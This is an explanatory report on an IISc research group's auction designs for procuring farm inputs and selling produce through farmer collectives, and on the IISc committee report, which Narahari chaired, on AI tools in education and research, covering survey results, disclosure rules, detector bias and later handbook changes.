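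Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on a simulated order for 7,500 packets of chili seed in five varieties. They set base prices after consulting people in the trade, assumed profit margins of 8 to 12 per cent and averaged 200 runs. The seed cost $95,811 without discounts and $89,891, about 6 per cent less, with quantity discounts of 2.5 to 10 per cent. When suppliers could instead offer a package of varieties at 10 per cent off, it cost $87,873. Requiring between three and six winners, so that no supplier dominated, raised this last figure by about 1 per cent.

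These savings mostly reflect the discounts assumed in the simulation. A package discount of 2 per cent saved only $83. The baseline was the group's own auction without the discounts, not the prices farmers pay now, so the results do not support the authors' statement that the method will be cheaper than traditional ones. The authors do acknowledge "a wide gap" between a simulation and practical use.

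### Fair to whom?

In *Designing Fair, Cost-optimal Auctions based on Deep Learning for Procuring Agricultural Inputs* (2023), Bhardwaj, Ahmed and colleagues try to fix two weaknesses of the VCG version, which does not minimise the collective's bill or measure fairness between bidders. They measure fairness by *envy*, the most a supplier could gain by swapping its own order and payment for another supplier's. Suppose two suppliers both have costs of $10 a packet. One sells 100 packets for $1,100 and gains $100, and the other sells 50 for $525 and gains $25. The second envies the first by $75.

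This definition therefore covers only fairness to suppliers. It does not cover how the collective divides seed among its members or whether the smallest farmers get the same terms as the rest. Farmers are supposed to benefit from lower prices and better quality.

No auction can have all the properties the group wants, so they train a neural network to come close. One part of the network uses the bids to divide the order among suppliers, and another sets the payments, which are never below the suppliers' reported costs. During training, a separate search finds false bids that would be profitable for a supplier. The network is penalized for these, and also for high total payments, envy and using too few suppliers. Honest bidding is therefore close to the best choice on average, for bids like those in training, whereas under VCG it is proven to be the best choice in every case.

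The table gives the average cost in US dollars for invented orders of 5,000 and 10,000 units, and for case studies of one chili seed variety and a pesticide. "Three winners or similar" means a minimum number of winning suppliers, which was three for the invented orders.

| Auction | 5,000 units | 10,000 units | Chili seed, 2,000 packets | Pesticide, 5,000 packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 27,935 | 52,930 | 34,880 | 14,560 |
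| VCG, three winners or similar | 30,550 | 60,100 | 36,000 | 14,710 |
| Lowest cost | 27,550 | 51,950 | 34,760 | 14,300 |
| Lowest cost, low envy | 27,700 | 52,350 | 34,960 | 14,490 |
| Lowest cost, three winners or similar | 29,050 | 56,800 | 34,770 | 14,390 |
| Lowest cost, low envy, three winners or similar | 29,600 | 54,050 | 35,225 | 14,640 |

The authors prefer the last auction. It costs between 0.5 and 10 per cent less than VCG with a minimum number of winners, but more than plain VCG in every comparison. Reducing envy on its own raises the lowest cost by between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent, and the farmers pay the difference. The sums are small. In the pesticide case, 1,000 farmers pay an extra $190 in total, or 19 cents each. A collective might accept that to keep suppliers bidding, but the paper does not test whether reducing envy keeps them bidding.

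One result looks wrong. For 10,000 units, adding the envy requirement to the minimum number of winners cuts the cost from $56,800 to $54,050. An extra requirement cannot reduce the lowest possible cost, so the network had probably not found the cheapest auction without the envy requirement.

### Have farmers used it?

The group visited two collectives near Bengaluru, Anekal and Rajaghatta, each with about 1,000 members, and spoke to pesticide suppliers before writing the price lists for that case study. But all the costs in both papers come from simulations.

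In 2022 the researchers were still trying to persuade collectives to adopt the auctions. A year later they reported "euphoria" at the two collectives they had visited and wrote that they were putting the auctions into use there. They expected it to be hard to convince farmers that the mechanisms would work, and they linked this to the task of explaining them. A neural network may be harder to explain than a second-price rule.

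The project with Bharat Electronics, called PROMISE (Procurement Mechanisms for Inputs and Services), began in December 2022 and won a technology award at an AI summit in Bengaluru in July 2024. NABARD published findings from its own project in April 2024. In May 2025 the lab ran a workshop on algorithms and apps for crops, mainly paddy. These events show official interest, but neither the papers nor the lab's news page reports a completed purchase, a price that farmers paid or the number of farmers served.

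Credit may be a bigger obstacle than auction design. A better auction lowers the price of seed but doesn't provide loans. Farmers depend on intermediaries because intermediaries lend to them, and the collectives told the researchers that they lacked the money to buy in bulk efficiently.

### Selling crops and storing carbon

The group's newer work addresses what farmers earn. In *Deep Learning Based Auction Design for Selling Agricultural Produce through Farmer Collectives*, Bhardwaj, Rao and colleagues (2025) design an auction in which the collective sells produce to large and retail buyers, with discounts for quantity. The auction aims to maximise *Nash social welfare*, which multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them. Gains of 12 and 1 have a larger total than gains of 5 and 5, but a smaller product (12 against 25). The measure favours balance without looking only at the worst-off.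 This makes it a better fit for a market meant to help both farmers and buyers, though the collective still has to divide its income among its members.

That problem of division arises directly in carbon farming, in which farmers manage soil and trees to store carbon and sell credits for it. IISc lists AI and game theory for carbon farming first among Narahari's research topics. *Carbon Farming* (2026), a survey, proposes that smallholders join together to cut the cost of measuring and verifying the carbon, and share the income by a rule such as the Shapley value. It suggests mechanism design for carbon markets only as an interesting possibility. *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (2026) takes up the cooperative approach. It is unclear whether Narahari contributed to either paper. Sharing income by such a rule would apply fairness to the farmers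 themselves, which the auctions for seed and pesticide do not.

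## What did the committee he chaired say about bias and responsibility in AI use?

Narahari and his students treat fairness in their research as a condition that an algorithm must meet, whereas the committee he chaired at IISc had to decide how students and staff should use tools such as ChatGPT. The institute's director set it up on 21 August 2023 to study the benefits and problems of AI tools in teaching, advise faculty, collect good practice from elsewhere, explore "innovative and ethical uses" and suggest ways to keep assessment honest. The members added research to the committee's remit.

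The result was *Emerging AI Tools for Education and Research* (Devarajan, Gadgil and colleagues, 2024; "the AI tools report"), dated 10 January 2024. Narahari is one of its ten authors, and it gives their joint view, so no sentence in it can be attributed to him alone. The same ten people presented the findings to the engineering faculty in slides dated 8 January 2024 (Khan, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024). Their slides for the science faculty (Khan, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) have 3 December 2023 in the footer, but both sets place the two talks on the same day.

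### What students and faculty wanted

The committee sent out questionnaires in October and November 2023, and 525 students and 97 faculty members replied. Over 95 per cent of the students wanted IISc to allow AI tools in coursework and research papers, but they disagreed about the conditions. For coursework, 40 per cent wanted free use with attribution, 26 per cent wanted no restrictions and 26 per cent wanted AI allowed only for certain tasks, such as writing. For research papers, the most popular choice was to allow it only for certain tasks, at 39 per cent. The options for coursework add up to 92 per cent and those for research papers to 93 per cent, so a few students in favour presumably gave some other answer.

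The students chose whether to reply, and those who already liked AI tools may have been more likely to. Engineers were also better represented than scientists. The 95 per cent figure may therefore overstate support among students as a whole.

Faculty were less sure, and 39 per cent had not yet thought about what AI policy they preferred for their own courses. Another 35 per cent would sometimes encourage AI and 12 per cent would strongly disallow it. Half of the faculty based at least a fifth of the course grade on unsupervised work, where AI use is hardest to prevent. The committee also reports that 31 per cent accepted AI for checking spelling and grammar and only 11 per cent for homework. But the figures for the six listed uses add up to 95 per cent, so they may be shares of all the boxes ticked, in which case more than 31 per cent of the faculty accepted AI for spelling and grammar.

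### Who answers for the work

The committee's main rule is that people are "wholly responsible" for whatever they submit, including anything a machine wrote. A student who copies a false statement from ChatGPT has made a false statement. An AI tool cannot be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The committee found the same policy at *Nature* and at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists.

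Devarajan and colleagues also hold the user responsible for plagiarism when a model, which learns from other people's writing, repeats their ideas without credit. This is a lot to ask, because a student will find it much harder to trace where a proof came from than to check whether it is correct.

For theses and papers, the committee adapted ACM's rules on disclosure, which become stricter as the machine does more of the work.

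| What the author used AI for | What the author must disclose |
|---|---|
| Improving the grammar or clarity of existing text | Nothing |
| Generating a few phrases or sentences | A footnote at that point and a general note in the acknowledgements |
| Generating new text, images, tables or code | The use and its extent, in the methods or acknowledgements |
| Generating entire sections | Which sections, which tools and versions, the prompts and any later editing |

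The committee would let authors use AI to generate entire sections only for material such as a review of related work, not for "novel results or interpretations". ACM had used that phrase only to point out that some parts of a paper matter more than others. The committee turned it into a prohibition and proposed adding it to IISc's student handbook. The prohibition fits badly with the rest of the report, which says that scientists always use the best tools available and praises AI systems for improving mathematical bounds and predicting protein structures.

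On confidential data, the committee tells users to treat anything they type into an AI tool as if they had posted it publicly, unless they have strong reasons to trust the tool. Companies may train their models on what users type, and a model may later reveal it to someone else. A professor who pastes a colleague's unpublished paper into a chatbot for a summary would break this rule.

### One assignment under four policies

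The committee sorts course policies on AI use into "prohibited", "allowed with attribution", "encouraged" and "mandatory", and recommends "allowed with attribution" as the default. Programmes, divisions, departments and instructors can each set a different policy. The most specific policy applies, so an instructor's policy overrides the department's.

The report does not define the four policies further, but one of its examples helps show how they would work. A student has to write a short program that counts the different words of at least three letters in a list, ignoring capitalization. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, solved this when somebody pasted in the question.

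- If the course prohibits AI, she must write the program herself, and handing in Copilot's version is misconduct.
- If it allows AI with attribution, she may hand in Copilot's version as long as she says where it came from.
- If it encourages AI, the instructor recommends Copilot, perhaps to leave time for a harder problem, but she can do without it.
- If AI is mandatory, she has to use it, for example to find the mistakes in a program that it wrote.

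The program might also have to handle differences between British and American spelling. Copilot got a variant of this kind wrong. A student who submitted its answer would lose marks, even in a course that encouraged AI, because she is responsible for checking it.

One weakness of the default is that a student who hands in Copilot's program and says so has followed the rule but may have learned nothing. The committee does not say how many marks she should get. If instructors give her fewer, students will have a reason to hide their use of AI, and instructors have no reliable way to detect it. Narahari has taught for years about how to give people a reason to be honest, but the report doesn't discuss disclosure in those terms.

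### Bias in the models and in the detectors

The committee says little about bias in the models themselves. They are trained mostly on English text. Meta's LLaMA model got over 80 per cent of its training text from copies of web pages. Khan and colleagues add that most tools "overrepresent concepts, notions and knowledge about certain geographies". A student who asks how farmers usually sell their crops might therefore get an answer that suits Iowa better than Karnataka. The committee warns that such biases can affect research results, and hopes that future tools will support the major Indian languages.

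These are sensible warnings, but the committee did not test them. It reports asking GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, 18 mathematics questions, but reports no questions about how the model handles Indian languages, regions or social groups. The report does not mention caste or gender.

It goes into more detail about software that claims to detect AI-written text. Most detectors look for statistical differences between human and machine writing, and they often flag work that people wrote themselves. Devarajan and colleagues quote a committee at Cornell University, which warned of "bias against non-native speakers". If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work, five students in a class of 100 honest students will be falsely accused, and with such a bias most of them would be non-native English speakers. According to the slides, human judges are also prone to errors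 and biases.

This matters a good deal at IISc, where, according to the committee, many students need help with English. These students have the most to gain from an AI tool that improves their writing, and a detector is also most likely to flag their work as AI-generated. The committee's exemption for grammar and clarity is therefore one of its more useful contributions to fairness, though the committee does not present it that way.

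The committee hoped that *watermarking* would help identify AI-written text. At each step, watermarking randomly splits the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, in a way that can be repeated later, and makes the model more likely to pick a green one. If half the words are green at each step, a person will use about half green words by chance, so a long text with far more than half probably came from the model. This should be fairer to non-native speakers because it doesn't depend on how polished the writing is, but it works only on models whose developers add the watermark.

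### The case against a ban

The poor state of detection was also one of the committee's main arguments against banning AI tools. A ban would be hard to enforce, students would dislike it, and it would leave them unprepared for jobs that require them to use AI. The committee cites a study by MIT economists in which 453 professionals did writing tasks typical of their work. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher.

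The opposing worry is that students will stop learning. The committee calls it a realistic danger that "only the machines learn, not the students", but replies that people once made gloomy predictions about search engines too, and that software such as MATLAB did not end calculation on paper. The comparison with search engines is weak, because a search engine finds material for an essay but does not write it. The MIT study doesn't resolve the worry either, because it measured how well people worked with the tool, and a student's grade is supposed to show what she can do without it.

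The committee's practical suggestions are better. Instructors could set harder problems, or show students a plausible but wrong answer from an AI tool and ask them to find the error. They could also hold oral exams, though some faculty doubted that these would work in classes of 50 or more. The committee also suggested a supervised exam of four to eight hours, with books but no internet, which leaves time for difficult questions.

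### What has changed since

The report's account of what AI can do is now out of date. On problems from a graduate course in randomised algorithms, GPT-4 scored 39 out of 60, the same as the median student, and 48 with hints. It also made some strange mistakes. For example, it claimed that a function that always increases must grow without limit, though such a function can level off towards a ceiling. When the testers asked it to disprove the claim, it did so correctly. Khan and colleagues concluded that AI tools were "very poor at judging correctness". AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer can check.

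IISc adopted most of the committee's wording, including the prohibition on using AI for novel results, in its *Student Information Handbook* (2024), and kept the prohibition in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition, updated that July, omits it. Students may now use AI in research if their supervisor approves, they take care and they acknowledge it. The rules on confidential data and on responsibility for errors remain.

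IISc now tells instructors to state at the start of a course whether they permit AI in homework, projects and exams. This is clearer than four categories, but none of the three editions includes the committee's default in its academic integrity rules. If an instructor forgets to set a policy, students know that they must acknowledge AI tools but not whether they may use them. The penalties for misconduct in a course range from zero marks on the assignment to a failing grade. IISc's public web page on *Academic Integrity* still does not mention AI.

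The report also led to a panel discussion on 18 July 2024, during the symposium that Narahari's current and former students organised. In its announcement, *The Impact of AI on the Future of Research and Academia* (2024), IISc named him as the committee's chair and listed questions for the panel. One was whether unequal access to AI computing would increase inequality, a subject the report had barely covered. The panellists included Siddhartha Gadgil, a mathematician from the committee, and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. Narahari was not listed as a speaker, and the announcement does not record what anyone said.

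### Other Indian universities

IIT Delhi issued guidelines in May 2025, the first of the Indian Institutes of Technology to do so, according to The Week's *AI-generated work should be disclosed to ensure transparency* (2025). Its disclosure rule is stricter than IISc's. Business Standard reports that people must disclose any work that AI has "generated, assisted, or influenced", which on its face includes correcting grammar. ThePrint's *To use or not, is no longer the question* reports that all 427 students in the 2024 survey behind the guidelines had used AI for help with writing. If they all obeyed the rule, nearly every assignment would carry a notice, and instructors would learn very little from the notices.

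Two other institutions have rules closer to IISc's. BMSIT&M, an engineering college in Bengaluru, approved an *AI tools Usage Policy* (2025) that requires citation, makes users responsible for accuracy and bars confidential data from AI tools. IISER Pune's *Guidelines on Generative AI Usage* cover theses, assignments, talks, posters and videos. They define generative AI by what it does, so that they will still apply when the name of the technology changes.

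Many teachers have changed how they examine students. ThePrint reports that faculty at BITS Pilani have replaced assignments with oral exams, and that many professors at Delhi University accept only handwritten work. One of them admitted that this was not foolproof, but thought that students would at least read the topic while copying it out. A professor at IIT Kharagpur asked students to correct answers written by ChatGPT, which is roughly what the IISc committee had suggested. A Delhi University student from a Hindi-speaking region told ThePrint about often using AI to write assignments in English to compete with classmates. Handwriting rules don't help such a student, and IISc's exemption would cover help with the English but not with the ideas.
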